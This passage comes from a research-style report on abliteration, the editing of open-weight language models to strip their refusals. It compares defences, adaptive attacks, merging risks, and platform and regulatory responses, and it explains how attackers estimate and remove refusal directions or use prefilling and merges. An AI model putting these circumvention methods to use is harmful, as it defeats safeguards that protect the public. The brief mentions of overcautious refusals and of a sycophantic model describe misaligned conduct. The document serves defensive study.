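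After abliteration, refusal rates were at or near zero for all three models. The 14B model then added the flaw successfully in 88% to 97% of cases and the 7B model in 89% to 90%, but the 3B model did so in only 25% to 48%. The 3B model had hardly refused before the edit, so refusal can't explain its failures. More than 93% of the edited models' programs were still valid code, so the edit hadn't simply broken their ability to write programs.

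Other tests also show that a model that no longer refuses may not be much help. In Young's main comparison, a separate classifier labelled as harmful 75% of the answers that the judge didn't count as refusals. Young also cites David and Gervais, who found that removing one direction raised a model's unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but its score on security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50.

The danger of an edited model therefore depends mainly on what it learned before safety training. The flat hazardous knowledge scores that Hu and colleagues measured suggest that most of that knowledge survives safety training. A small model that knows little about dangerous subjects still can't help much with them after abliteration, while a highly capable one may become much more dangerous. Abliteration doesn't add knowledge, though fine-tuning or documents in the prompt could fill some gaps.

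### Why refusal separates so easily from ability

One explanation is that a model acquires most of its abilities before safety training begins, so safety training can succeed by adding a small change that diverts harmful requests to a refusal. Removing that change leaves the older abilities intact. The small share of critical weights that Wei and colleagues found fits this explanation. Similarly, Lee and colleagues, cited by Young, found that preference training taught a model to bypass its ability to produce toxic text but left that ability in place.

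But Kissane and colleagues, cited by Joad and colleagues, found that base models already refuse a substantial number of harmful requests. Safety training may therefore strengthen an existing tendency, which could be why such a small change is enough.

Another possibility is that recognising harm and refusing to help are separate steps. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes work by Zhao and colleagues, who found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. A model could still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak had suppressed its refusal. If abliteration also stops recognised harm from leading to refusal, the edited model still interprets the request correctly and can use everything it learned in training to answer. But the edit may not remove only the refusal step. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their direction might represent "harm"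 or "danger" instead, or might have no simple meaning.

The training examples may also be too uniform. If nearly every refusal starts with a similar apology, a model can learn a single signal that triggers all of them and is easy to remove. Young cites an experiment by Labunets on a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. More varied refusal openings spread refusal over more directions, which made removing a single direction less effective. That could explain Olmo 3.1's resistance to direction-based edits, but Young didn't measure how refusal was spread across directions in that model.

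Some of the apparent separation between refusal and other abilities may come from the choice of tests. Maths and general-knowledge questions have little to do with refusing, so they are unlikely to reveal damage to related abilities. Scores did fall on TruthfulQA, which is more closely related to refusing. Young also cites Fafuła's finding that edited models made more optimistic decisions on a task that hadn't triggered any refusals.

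The order of training is the most broadly supported explanation because it accounts for both why ordinary skills survive and the 3B coding model's continued failures. It is also compatible with recognition and refusal being separate steps. Uniform training examples could explain why removing a single direction is often enough, but the direct evidence comes from one very small model. More varied training might force an attacker to remove several directions or use an edit that doesn't depend on directions. The optimisation-based edit already left Olmo 3.1 refusing only 10.8% of harmful requests.

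## Defences against the removal of refusal

Developers have to build defences against abliteration into the weights before publishing them, because someone who wants harmful answers won't install a later fix. Some defences train the model to refuse even without its refusal direction, and others make that direction hard for an attacker to find. Two broader approaches, which also defend against fine-tuning attacks, are training the model to resist tampering in general and leaving dangerous material out of the training data.

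### Training refusal to survive the edit

The most direct defence is to simulate the attack during training. ReFAT, short for refusal feature adversarial training, removes the refusal direction from the model's internal state during training and teaches the model to refuse anyway. DeepRefusal removes the direction at random points in training. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) proposed ART, which adds a simulated abliteration to other kinds of defensive training. In their tests, ART cut the success of abliteration by 10% to 20%. Extended-refusal fine-tuning instead spreads refusal over more positions in the text, so that refusal depends less on any one of them.

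Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, point out that these methods all leave a clear difference between the model's internal states on harmful and harmless requests, so an attacker can measure the defended model and find a usable direction again.

ReFAT's results have been uneven. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) tested the published ReFAT version of Llama 3 8B in *Decoy Direction Optimization*. Ordinary direction removal succeeded on 4.4% of harmful requests on the ReFAT model, compared with 85.1% on the undefended model. But an automated search for the most effective version of the edit raised the ReFAT model's figure to 85.3%. The ReFAT model also answered only 60.4% of harmless requests that look dangerous, compared with 94.8% for the original. When Muhamed and colleagues applied ReFAT to other models themselves, ordinary removal succeeded 8.4% of the time on Qwen3 8B and 57.6%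 on Mistral 7B.

### Hiding the direction

An attacker estimates the refusal direction by comparing a model's average internal states. Two defences from 2026 corrupt this comparison by editing the model's weights, without retraining it.

*Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, August 2026) describes a defence that edits parts of the model to write a small random vector, called an alias, in place of the usual refusal signal. It also edits later parts to respond to the alias much as they did to the original signal. The model should still refuse, but the attacker's comparison no longer shows the refusal direction clearly.

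Truong measured the effect with a refusal score, which is higher when a model refuses more. Abliteration lowered the score of Llama 3 8B from 10.03 to 5.69. With aliases in place, the score after abliteration was 7.85, a gain of 2.16 points. Aliases raised the score of abliterated Gemma 2 9B by 14.70 points, from −16.01 to −1.31.

Scores in the paper run from about −18 to 10, so these are not percentage points. Truong doesn't define the score, but it may be a log-odds scale, on which zero means that refusing and complying are equally likely. If so, the defended Gemma would still comply more often than it refused. Truong acknowledges that the attack partly succeeds on that model. The defence also lowered Gemma's accuracy on GSM8K maths questions from 56.2% to 33.6%, while Llama's fell by only 1.4 points.

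The second defence, which Muhamed and colleagues published in September, leaves the refusal signal alone and adds a much stronger one beside it. A few little-used units in the network react to harmful requests by writing a large vector at a right angle to the refusal direction. Suppose harmful and harmless requests differ by 7 along the refusal direction, and the decoy adds a difference of 70 at a right angle to it. The cosine similarity between the attacker's estimate and the refusal direction is then

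7 / √(7² + 70²) ≈ 0.10

instead of 1, so the attacker mostly removes the decoy.

Making the decoys perpendicular gives little protection on its own. When Muhamed and colleagues pointed them in random perpendicular directions on Llama 3 8B, ordinary removal still succeeded 72.3% of the time. They reduced this to 1.8% by optimising the decoys against a simulated attack. The automated search still succeeded 18% of the time, compared with 88.7% on the undefended model.

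One optimisation run for the decoys took about two minutes on a single data-centre graphics processor. The defended model scored 1.3 points lower on MMLU and answered 91.6% of harmless requests that look dangerous, about three percentage points fewer than before. Ordinary removal of refusal succeeded less than 10% of the time on all six model families in the main tests.

### Making harmful and harmless requests overlap

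INSEP, which Brugere, Jiang and their colleagues at JPMorgan Chase introduced in November 2026, tries to remove the difference that the attacker measures. They express it as

separability = (harmful mean − harmless mean)² / (harmful variance + harmless variance)

where each value is how far a request's internal state extends along the refusal direction. In the earlier two-number example, a harmful request extended 7 along that direction and a harmless one 0.4. If those were the two averages and each group had a variance of 1, separability would be 6.6² / 2, or about 21.8. If training moved the averages to 3.2 and 3.0, it would fall to 0.02, and a comparison of averages would tell the attacker almost nothing.

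INSEP also trains the model to keep its original refusals and its original answers to harmless requests. Without this, training could make the two groups overlap by removing the model's ability to recognise harm, and the model would then stop refusing. Each training step re-estimates the direction and concentrates on the requests that are still easiest to separate.

In measurements on Llama 3.2 1B, the method worked as intended. Before training, a randomly chosen harmful request extended further along the direction than a harmless one 99.7% of the time. After training, this fell to 48.8%, which is close to chance. The model could still tell the two kinds of request apart, because another direction separated them 99.9% of the time. But the model kept refusing when Brugere and colleagues removed that other direction, which seems to track what a request is about rather than whether to refuse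 it.

### Which defences held

Brugere and colleagues also ran the broadest comparison of these defences so far, with seven defences, five attacks and eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. Besides INSEP, they tested ReFAT, ART, refusal aliases and three methods that weren't designed to resist abliteration. Of these three, representation rerouting (also called circuit breakers) disrupts the internal states that lead to harmful answers, latent adversarial training (LAT) trains a model to behave safely despite disturbances to its internal states, and Booster protects against harmful fine-tuning.

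Four of the attacks edit the weights: one removes a single direction, one removes it with an offset, one removes several directions, and one searches automatically for the best edit. In the fifth, prefilling, the attacker leaves the weights unchanged and writes the opening words of the model's answer so that it begins by agreeing to help.

A classifier scored each answer from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully harmful). Low harm can be misleading, because a broken model doesn't help anybody. Brugere and colleagues therefore also calculated

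overall score = (1 − harm) × answer quality × share of MMLU accuracy kept

Answer quality is the lowest of three figures: the share of answers that are coherent, the share that address the question, and the share of harmless requests that the model doesn't refuse. The table gives averages over the eight models, or seven for refusal aliases.

| Defence | Harm: one direction | Harm: with offset | Harm: several directions | Harm: automated search | Harm: prefilling | Overall score, average attack | Overall score, worst attack |
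|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.080 | 0.104 | 0.113 | 0.081 | 0.036 | 0.799 | 0.741 |
| Rerouting | 0.281 | 0.286 | 0.242 | 0.571 | 0.161 | 0.563 | 0.323 |
| ART | 0.368 | 0.386 | 0.351 | 0.371 | 0.286 | 0.556 | 0.403 |
| LAT | 0.436 | 0.043 | 0.139 | 0.506 | 0.003 | 0.517 | 0.215 |
| Booster | 0.353 | 0.387 | 0.229 | 0.645 | 0.273 | 0.474 | 0.225 |
| None | 0.455 | 0.462 | 0.418 | 0.820 | 0.339 | 0.469 | 0.170 |
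| ReFAT | 0.643 | 0.563 | 0.518 | 0.704 | 0.503 | 0.391 | 0.230 |
| Refusal aliases | 0.126 | 0.137 | 0.132 | 0.215 | 0.200 | 0.378 | 0.326 |

INSEP was the only defence that held against all five attacks and left the models usable. Its weakest result was against the removal of several directions, which its training doesn't address. LAT almost completely stopped prefilling but failed against the automated search. Models trained with ReFAT resisted four of the five attacks less well than undefended models did. Brugere and colleagues did their own ReFAT training, whereas ReFAT's developers trained the model that resisted ordinary removal so well.

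Refusal aliases had the second-lowest harm scores but the lowest average overall score, because they badly damaged several models. A test that measured only harm would have ranked two failures first. On Gemma 2 2B, refusal aliases reduced the harm score to 0.007, but the model then gave direct answers to only 17% of questions. LAT reached a harm score of 0.003 on Llama 3.2 1B, but the model refused about 86% of harmless requests.

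INSEP had much smaller side effects. After INSEP training, Qwen2.5 7B kept the same MMLU accuracy and accepted 93.6% of harmless requests, down from 94.9%. The side effects were worst in Microsoft's Phi-4, which refused about 22% of harmless requests after the training.

The comparison favours INSEP in some ways, since its developers ran it and used the other defences at their default settings. To check the effect of settings, they tried 100 versions each of five defences on Qwen2.5 7B. The best rerouting model scored 0.763 overall, up from 0.459, and the best alias model 0.743, up from 0.416. INSEP scored 0.864 at its default settings. Poor settings therefore explain much of the gap in average scores. But despite its higher average, the tuned rerouting model still had a harm score of 0.824 when an attacker removed just one direction.

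The attackers also estimated the refusal direction from mostly the same collections of requests that INSEP had trained on. When Brugere and colleagues repeated the ordinary attack on Llama 3.2 1B with requests from a separate collection, harm stayed at 0.033. The decoy-direction defence came out after they ran the benchmark, so nobody has compared the two most promising defences directly.

### Why the attacker has to adapt

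Attackers can read about a published defence, so a fair test needs an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and adjusts to it. If the defence has moved the refusal direction, an attacker who reuses the direction measured on the original model will fail, but one who measures it again on the defended model might still succeed.

Muhamed and colleagues tried several simpler edits on Llama 3 8B before settling on decoys. One rotated the refusal direction and another rerouted the refusal signal. When the attacker re-estimated the direction on the edited model, the attack succeeded 68% of the time against rotation and 86% against rerouting, compared with 85.1% against no defence. This rerouting was a quick edit to the weights, not the trained method in the benchmark. Rotation changes the direction of the difference between harmful and harmless requests but not its size, so an attacker can find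 it again by repeating the comparison.

The attacker then had up to eight rounds. In each round, the attacker measured the remaining difference and removed it, keeping all earlier removals in place. This attack succeeded against every defence. Its highest success rate in any round was 58% against RepBend, a trained defence that reshapes internal states, 60% against ReFAT, 65% against a version of the decoys built for repeated attacks, and 75% against circuit breakers. The three trained defences had kept the rate below 5% against ordinary removal.

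Repeated attacks also made the models worse at conversation, though most could still hold one. On a ten-point test where the original Llama scored 7.89, the decoy model scored 5.82 after eight rounds of attack, RepBend 6.17 and ReFAT 4.01.

INSEP hasn't been tested against attackers who work in repeated rounds like these. The attackers in its benchmark measured each defended model afresh and kept their most effective edit, which is more than many earlier studies allowed. One additional experiment suggests that searching further would help them. On Llama 3.2 1B, Brugere and colleagues let the attacker measure the direction at any of the last five positions in the prompt instead of only the final one. INSEP's worst harm score rose to 0.328, compared with 0.795 for the undefended model. Training INSEP at all five positions lowered the score to 0.133 but took 500 training steps instead of 150.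 The defence therefore depends on the developer covering every place where an attacker might look.

### Training against tampering in general

Tamirisa and colleagues introduced tamper-resistant training in 2024 with a method called TAR. As Kuo and colleagues describe it, each training step begins with a simulated attack that puts a copy of the model through several steps of harmful fine-tuning. The method measures how readily the attacked copy gives harmful answers, then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would do less damage. A second part of the training keeps ordinary answers close to those of the original model. The aim is to find weights from which fine-tuning can't easily restore harmful behaviour.

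A related method, SEAM, leaves harmful fine-tuning possible but trains the model so that any change that makes harmful answers more likely also makes the model worse at everything else.

Both methods are meant to defend against an attacker who trains the model. Kuo and colleagues tested what happens when the attacker uses abliteration instead. They measured the share of harmful BeaverTails requests that each version of Llama 3.1 8B answered.

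| Safeguard | No attack | Prefilling | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 13% | 20% | 85% |
| SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% |
| TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% |

SEAM gave almost no protection against abliteration, which makes sense because abliteration involves no fine-tuning that could backfire. TAR was much more effective. The abliteration figures favour the attacker because they count a request as answered if any of 96 versions of the edit worked. When the attacker had to choose one version in advance, the TAR model answered 6% of requests and the SEAM model still answered 58%.

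TAR does much less well against fine-tuning, the attack it was built for. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine attacks, most of them forms of fine-tuning. For each model and attack, they searched for the settings that made the model most harmful without lowering its score on a general knowledge test by more than a tenth. Every model reached a harm score above 0.74 out of 1 under at least one attack. These included versions of Llama 3 8B defended with TAR, ReFAT, circuit breakers and LAT. The team used weights released by the defences' developers, so poor retraining can't explain the failures.

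Developers' claims about their defences differ widely from the results of outside tests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, reports that papers on new defences often claim resistance to fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers attacked the same kinds of defence, the best withstood several hundred training steps. Methods that lasted longer tended to damage the model's knowledge and fluency.

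Defences designed for abliteration don't protect against fine-tuning. Brugere and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B for 100 steps, with and without these defences. The undefended model reached a harm score of 0.727, the model defended with INSEP reached 0.717, and models with the other six defences scored between 0.705 and 0.790. They tested only one small model, but no defence lowered the harm score by much. INSEP can stop someone who has only an abliteration tool, but anyone who can also fine-tune the model can easily get around it.

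### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

All the defences so far protect a model's tendency to refuse. Filtering the pretraining data instead limits what the model learns. If a model never learned how to make a pathogen more dangerous, an attacker who removes its refusals gets a model that complies but lacks that knowledge. Similarly, the small coding model complied when asked to add security flaws to programs but usually failed.

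The main example is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), in which O'Brien and colleagues filtered material related to biological threats out of a model's training data. According to the review by Casper and colleagues, which O'Brien co-wrote, the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model, and the model resisted thousands of steps of fine-tuning. That is about ten times as many steps as the best tamper-resistant training has withstood in outside tests, though the comparison is rough because the experiments differ. The filter's main drawback was that it also removed many harmless documents.

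Filtering doesn't always work. In their review, Casper and colleagues cite a study by Wallace and colleagues that found it ineffective in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. The review suggests that filtering works best when it removes a whole scientific field. It has had little effect when aimed at simple tendencies such as toxicity or at a narrow topic. Some subjects are also hard to remove without losing something useful. For example, a model that knows nothing about attacking computers may be poor at defending them. Developers also can't add this protection to a finished model without training it again from the start.

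A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues found that their model answered questions about biological threats well when the prompt included a text with the answer, such as a scientific paper. A model that can search the web might find such texts itself. A filtered model may search less well than one that knows the subject, just as a novice would probably search less well than an expert, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test on large models. Refusal would still be useful here unless the user had removed it.

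Fine-tuning can also restore the missing knowledge. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Collecting the dangerous texts to train on may be harder. Nobody knows how much of an obstacle this is, but it could be considerable for someone who lacks the expertise to recognise good material.

### Defended models in a merge

None of these experiments tested a merge. Brugere et al. and Muhamed et al. tested edits to the weights or internal states, as well as attacks through text, and the nine attacks in *TamperBench* don't include merging. Casper et al. list merging among the kinds of tampering that researchers have yet to study as an attack on tamper-resistant models.

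The arithmetic of merging gives some reason for concern. INSEP's protection is a small weight update on top of a chat model, so averaging the defended model equally with an undefended relative would halve it, just as it halves a safety update. Decoys could suffer more. A decoy's strength depends on three sets of edited weights that multiply one another, so halving each would leave about

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

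or an eighth of the signal, ignoring whatever the other model contributes. An equal average would also bring back half of the refusal signal that aliases replace. A real network might behave quite differently, but a developer who expects people to merge a defended model should measure this before relying on the defence.

Truong warns that aliases are useless if the attacker has the original model, because they can abliterate that instead. The attacker could then turn the abliterated copy into an "uncensored" update and add it to the defended model, as the study of 120 merges did with ordinary chat models. Running the same merges on models defended with INSEP, decoys or TAR would take little compute and would test whether those defences survive merging.

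Data filtering should hold up better against an accidental merge, because the other models would normally come from the same filtered base and lack the same knowledge. But if somebody fine-tunes that base on the missing material and publishes the result, other people could merge the knowledge into their own models without finding the dangerous texts or training on them.

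## Altered open-weight models in circulation and the rules for them

People who want a model without refusals don't have to edit one themselves, because others have already published thousands. In July 2026, Hugging Face, the best-known platform for sharing open-weight models, hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or heretic, according to Stokel-Walker's (2026) article for the news site Transformer, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. The last tag comes from Heretic, a free program that automates abliteration. In May, *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WYSU, 2026), a story by the US broadcaster NPR, reported more than 6,000 abliterated models alone, up from about 600 in 2024. Better tools probably explain much of the growth, since Heretic needs only two lines of instructions and can finish in a few minutes.

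### What a tag proves

The person who uploads a model chooses its tags, and nobody has to test the model first. The same tag can appear on a model that still refuses many requests after editing, or on one so badly damaged by the edit that its answers are useless. Some copies work as advertised, including the two that Young tested.

A count of models tagged as uncensored often includes the same edited model several times, in versions compressed to fit different computers. It also misses models whose refusals are weak for other reasons. Someone who merged a chat model with a specialist maths model and accidentally lost half of its refusals has no reason to tag the result as uncensored, and a malicious contributor has good reason to avoid the tag.

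Tags also don't show how people use the models, and the evidence on that is mostly anecdotal. WYSU's story mentions people on X who said they had made pornography with abliterated models, and a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI in planning an attack. On a cybercrime forum, a user who wanted an AI to make scam calls got a recommendation for Heretic.

### What the platform forbids and what it removed

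Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. As Stokel-Walker points out, a model without safeguards isn't necessarily designed for any of those purposes, so the policy allows most of the tagged models.

In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down an edited version of GLM-5.3, a powerful model from the Chinese company Z.ai, whose name advertised it as "abliterated for offensive cyber". In November, its uploader, Audnai, still had another abliterated GLM-5.3 on the platform, which people could download after accepting some conditions. Audnai claims that this version refuses just 7.5% of harmful requests. Models from other uploaders also stayed up. The creators of one described it as built for offensive cybersecurity and said they had tested its ability to generate working ransomware. Hugging Face didn't answer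 questions about why it had removed one model and not the others.

If a model's name determined whether it was removed, the policy controls how people advertise models more than what the models can do. An uploader could avoid removal by giving the same weights a blander name. But a platform can't infer an uploader's intentions from the weights, and checking a model's behaviour means running it. Casper and colleagues note that platforms struggle to identify and remove models that break their rules, and that nobody yet has the infrastructure to test thousands of models reliably.

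### A company that sells access

In September 2026, a Palo Alto start-up called Abliteration launched a model built on GLM-5.3 with many of the usual safeguards removed. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* reports that the company found and removed the mechanisms behind GLM-5.3's refusals through a process called orthogonalization, another name for the edit that Arditi and colleagues described. The company says the model's reasoning and coding skills are unchanged. That would be a better result than Young found for most edited models, though their average losses were usually small.

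The company offers the model for offensive cyber work, red-teaming and testing AI agents. Its co-founder, who goes by Devon, argues that defenders need to imitate attackers to move quickly, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*. Some security firms agree that such models are useful for advanced red-teaming, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models. Demand also comes from frustration with refusals. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, many customers complained that it refused harmless requests about cybersecurity and biology.

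Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, likened abliterated models to "sociopaths" and predicted that people would use them to do harm. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, objected that American companies could sell access to dangerous capabilities without regulation.

A company that sells access to a model can control its use more than one that publishes the weights. Abliteration's models do not write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm, so an operator can evidently keep some limits after removing refusals. An operator can also check customers' identities and close the accounts of those who misuse the model. At launch, however, Abliteration had no robust identity checks and let customers decide whether to use its moderation layer. The service also makes altered models easier to use, since few individuals own the hardware that the largest open-weight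 models need.

### Why a release can't be reversed

Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights because of safety concerns. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, who believed that no Chinese laboratory had publicly given this reason for a delay before. Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is in the weights, so anyone who runs the downloaded model can leave out the screening and monitoring.

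*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Anthropic, reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, puts the cost of removing the safeguards at about $1,200. He also reports that when Anthropic tested models on building complete attacks on a known flaw in Chrome, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release, succeeded in 56.

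Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had already called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model in its own published assessment.

A developer that discovers such a problem in a closed model can withdraw it. Casper and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which the company reversed after outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot withdraw gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because it is an open-weight model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. If a platform deletes a model, new users may have more trouble getting it, but existing copies keep working and their owners can share them elsewhere. The developer can publish a safer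 version, but users don't have to install it.

Attacks also improve after a release, while the released model stays the same. Meta published Llama 2 in July 2023, about a year before Arditi and colleagues showed that an edit along one direction could remove most of its refusals. The edit works on every copy, but a defence discovered on the same day would have protected only later models and copies whose users chose to apply it. The safeguards in an open-weight model therefore have to withstand attacks invented after its release. Memorised personal data poses the same problem, because a developer who learns that a model can reveal people's home addresses can delete its own copy but has to ask others to delete theirs.

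Nor can the developer see what people do with the model, which may run on a private computer with no internet connection. This makes the harm hard to measure. By October 6, more than a month after Z.ai released the weights, no one had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, according to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. Three weeks later, after a wave of critical software vulnerabilities had come to light, he published an essay that asked whether he had been wrong: Lambert (2026), *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*

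Neither the quiet month nor the wave of vulnerabilities is strong evidence. Attackers who run a model privately leave no record of which one they used, so a lack of attributed attacks doesn't mean there were none. Defenders also look for vulnerabilities, with both closed and open models, so a rise in disclosures may partly reflect their success.

### Who is responsible

Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models often pass through many hands in several countries, which makes it hard to determine who is accountable. Suppose a small company's chatbot starts helping people commit fraud. One firm trained the base model, a stranger fine-tuned a version of it with a hidden fault, a platform hosted that version, and the company merged it with another model and put the result online.

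The developer of the base model knows the most about its refusals and can test how easily they can be removed. It can't foresee every merge, but abliteration is now so easy and common that a developer could hardly call it unforeseeable.

In August 2026, the Trump administration introduced a framework under which the largest US developers voluntarily give the government new models for a safety check before release. Gizmodo reports that the government hadn't published details of the check, that all open-source models are exempt, and that no federal policy requires developers to build in particular safeguards. The exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds, because a check before release matters most for a model that nobody can withdraw afterwards. Even without the exemption, the framework wouldn't have covered GLM-5.3, because it applies to US developers and Z.ai is a Chinese company.

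Under the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model has to document it and, if the model is among the most powerful, assess and reduce serious risks. A person who modifies someone else's model can become a provider too. The European Commission explained when this happens in guidelines published in July 2025. The modification has to change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk significantly, and the Commission suggests a test based on computing:

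computing used for the modification > ⅓ × computing used to train the original

Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion fragments of text takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, based on a common estimate of six operations per weight for each fragment. The threshold is a third of that, or 2.1 × 10²⁴. Merging the model with a close relative takes perhaps ten operations per weight, or 7 × 10¹¹ in total, so the threshold is about three trillion times higher. Abliteration takes more computing because the model first has to process some requests, but it still costs only a few dollars.

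Making a model more capable usually takes a lot of training, so the amount of computing used is a reasonable guide to whether someone has done it. But it is a poor guide to whether someone has made a model less safe, because merging and editing can do that with almost no computing. The Commission calls its test indicative, so it may have room to treat these changes differently. Even so, most people who merge or edit models would probably read the guidelines and conclude that a provider's duties don't apply to them.

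A test based on behaviour would fit these cases better. It could measure whether the altered model answers many more harmful requests than the original did. A merge has several parents, and the safest would be a sensible standard because users might expect the merge to keep that parent's refusals. However, the result would depend on the requests and the judge, and the rule would apply to hobbyists who had weakened a model by accident. A provider's full duties would be excessive for these hobbyists, who could instead run a standard refusal test on the finished model and publish the score alongside it.

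Determined criminals can strip a model's safeguards themselves, but Stokel-Walker distinguishes this from offering ready-made copies to everyone. A platform could run a short refusal test on each popular upload, show the result, and restrict access to models built for harmful purposes. Removing models would mostly affect users who can't or won't make the edit themselves, and automated tools are making that group smaller. Heretic's developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, is already working to keep his program available in case platforms take down abliterated models.

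The deployer, which runs the finished model for other people, has the most practical control because it can test the merge, filter requests, keep records and shut the service down. How much blame it deserves could depend on what a reasonable check would have found. A company would have little excuse for skipping the short test that would have exposed TrojanMerge, but it could hardly have found a backdoor with a secret trigger. When someone runs an altered model alone at home, the deployer and the user are the same person, and nobody else can intervene.

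### Release tests, staged access and provenance

As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release. If developers published the results of such tests, users and regulators would know how much protection a model's refusals offer, and developers could be less inclined to overstate their safeguards.

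There is no agreed way to run these tests. Researchers measure resistance by the training steps, text, computing or human effort an attack requires, and a model that withstands one attack may fail against another. INSEP, for example, would have done well on a test that covered only abliteration, but it did almost nothing against fine-tuning. Developers could pass a narrow test with superficial safeguards. A useful test would combine several kinds of attack, including merging, and measure what the altered model can do as well as whether it refuses.

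Staged release gives a developer time to find problems while it can still act. The developer might first offer the model through its own interface, or to a small group, and publish the weights later. It can then learn how people use the model, but not what they will do to the weights, since they don't have them yet.

Casper and colleagues discuss some ways of giving people part of a model. In a split deployment, some layers run on the user's machine and the rest stay on the developer's servers, so the user can't merge or edit the complete model. However, the user's machine and the servers have to communicate for every fragment of text, which slows the model down, and an attacker may be able to reconstruct the missing layers. Nobody knows how much harder reconstruction gets as the model grows or the developer withholds more of it. Another idea is to release an encrypted model and let only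 the developer encrypt the inputs. Current methods are practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of many models people now merge. Locking a model to secure hardware is possible in principle, but smaller developers might not be able to afford it.

Provenance methods are meant to show where a model came from and how people have changed it. Researchers have reconstructed family trees of models from their weights alone and developed statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently. Developers can also add watermarks, which are hidden features that identify a model. Users can switch off watermarks that depend on how the software generates text, but those built into the weights are harder to remove.

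A merged model has several parents, which complicates its lineage, and averaging weights might dilute a watermark just as it dilutes a safety update. Even an incomplete record of lineage would help after someone discovered a malicious model, because a platform could look for merges that include it, remove them and warn the people who made them. The platform couldn't reach private copies, or a company that had merged the models on its own computers and never published the result.

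### The case for open weights

Almost every experiment on merging and weight editing in the preceding sections depended on models that researchers could download. Researchers found the refusal direction and showed how merged models leak personal data, often using models they hadn't built, and other teams could check the results. A developer can study its own closed model in the same way, but outsiders can't repeat the work unless the company gives them access. Casper and colleagues cite independent safety research on DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model close to the frontier when it was released, as an example of what open release makes possible.

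Open weights also protect users' privacy and independence. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending patients' records to another company. Vonk, who often argues for running models locally, likes that nobody can take such a model away, raise its price or quietly change it. He acknowledges that the same property makes GLM-5.3 dangerous, because its developer can't withdraw a copy that a criminal has downloaded.

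Open models are also usually cheaper, and people can retrain and combine them. According to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026), Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, thinks the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power. Weidmann made a similar argument about refusals, telling NPR that a very small set of companies decides what is acceptable, and that if only the powerful had unrestricted models, existing power structures would become permanent.

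Both sides of this debate have commercial interests. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wants more open US models, and his company sells the chips that run them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, favours more caution, and his company sells access to closed models.

People can have good reasons to want a model that refuses less. In July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model from Z.ai, to fight off an attacker after a commercial model had refused to help (SiliconANGLE, *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker*, 2026). Carleo and colleagues needed abliterated models to produce flawed programs for training security software. Law enforcement agencies might use altered models to simulate possible terrorist attacks.

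Most of these uses don't require a model that answers everything. A security tester needs help with exploits but not with explosives, yet abliteration usually removes both kinds of refusal. Arditi, whose work made the method possible, has called for a way to let people customise models without removing nearly all their safeguards, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the dispute. In the same article, Weidmann claims that most demand for unrestricted models comes from legitimate research. He may be right, but nobody can check because nobody can see how people use these models. Catherine Flick, a professor who studies the ethics of technology, thinks the potential benefits don't outweigh the risks.

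The risk of releasing an open model may depend on what it can do. Once people can download GLM-5.3 and remove its safeguards, another open model with the same abilities gives attackers little they don't already have. A more capable model gives a new ability to everyone who can run it, and its release can't be undone. This makes the timing of a release important. The best open models trail the closed ones by only a few months, so defenders have about that long to prepare before a closed model's abilities become openly available.

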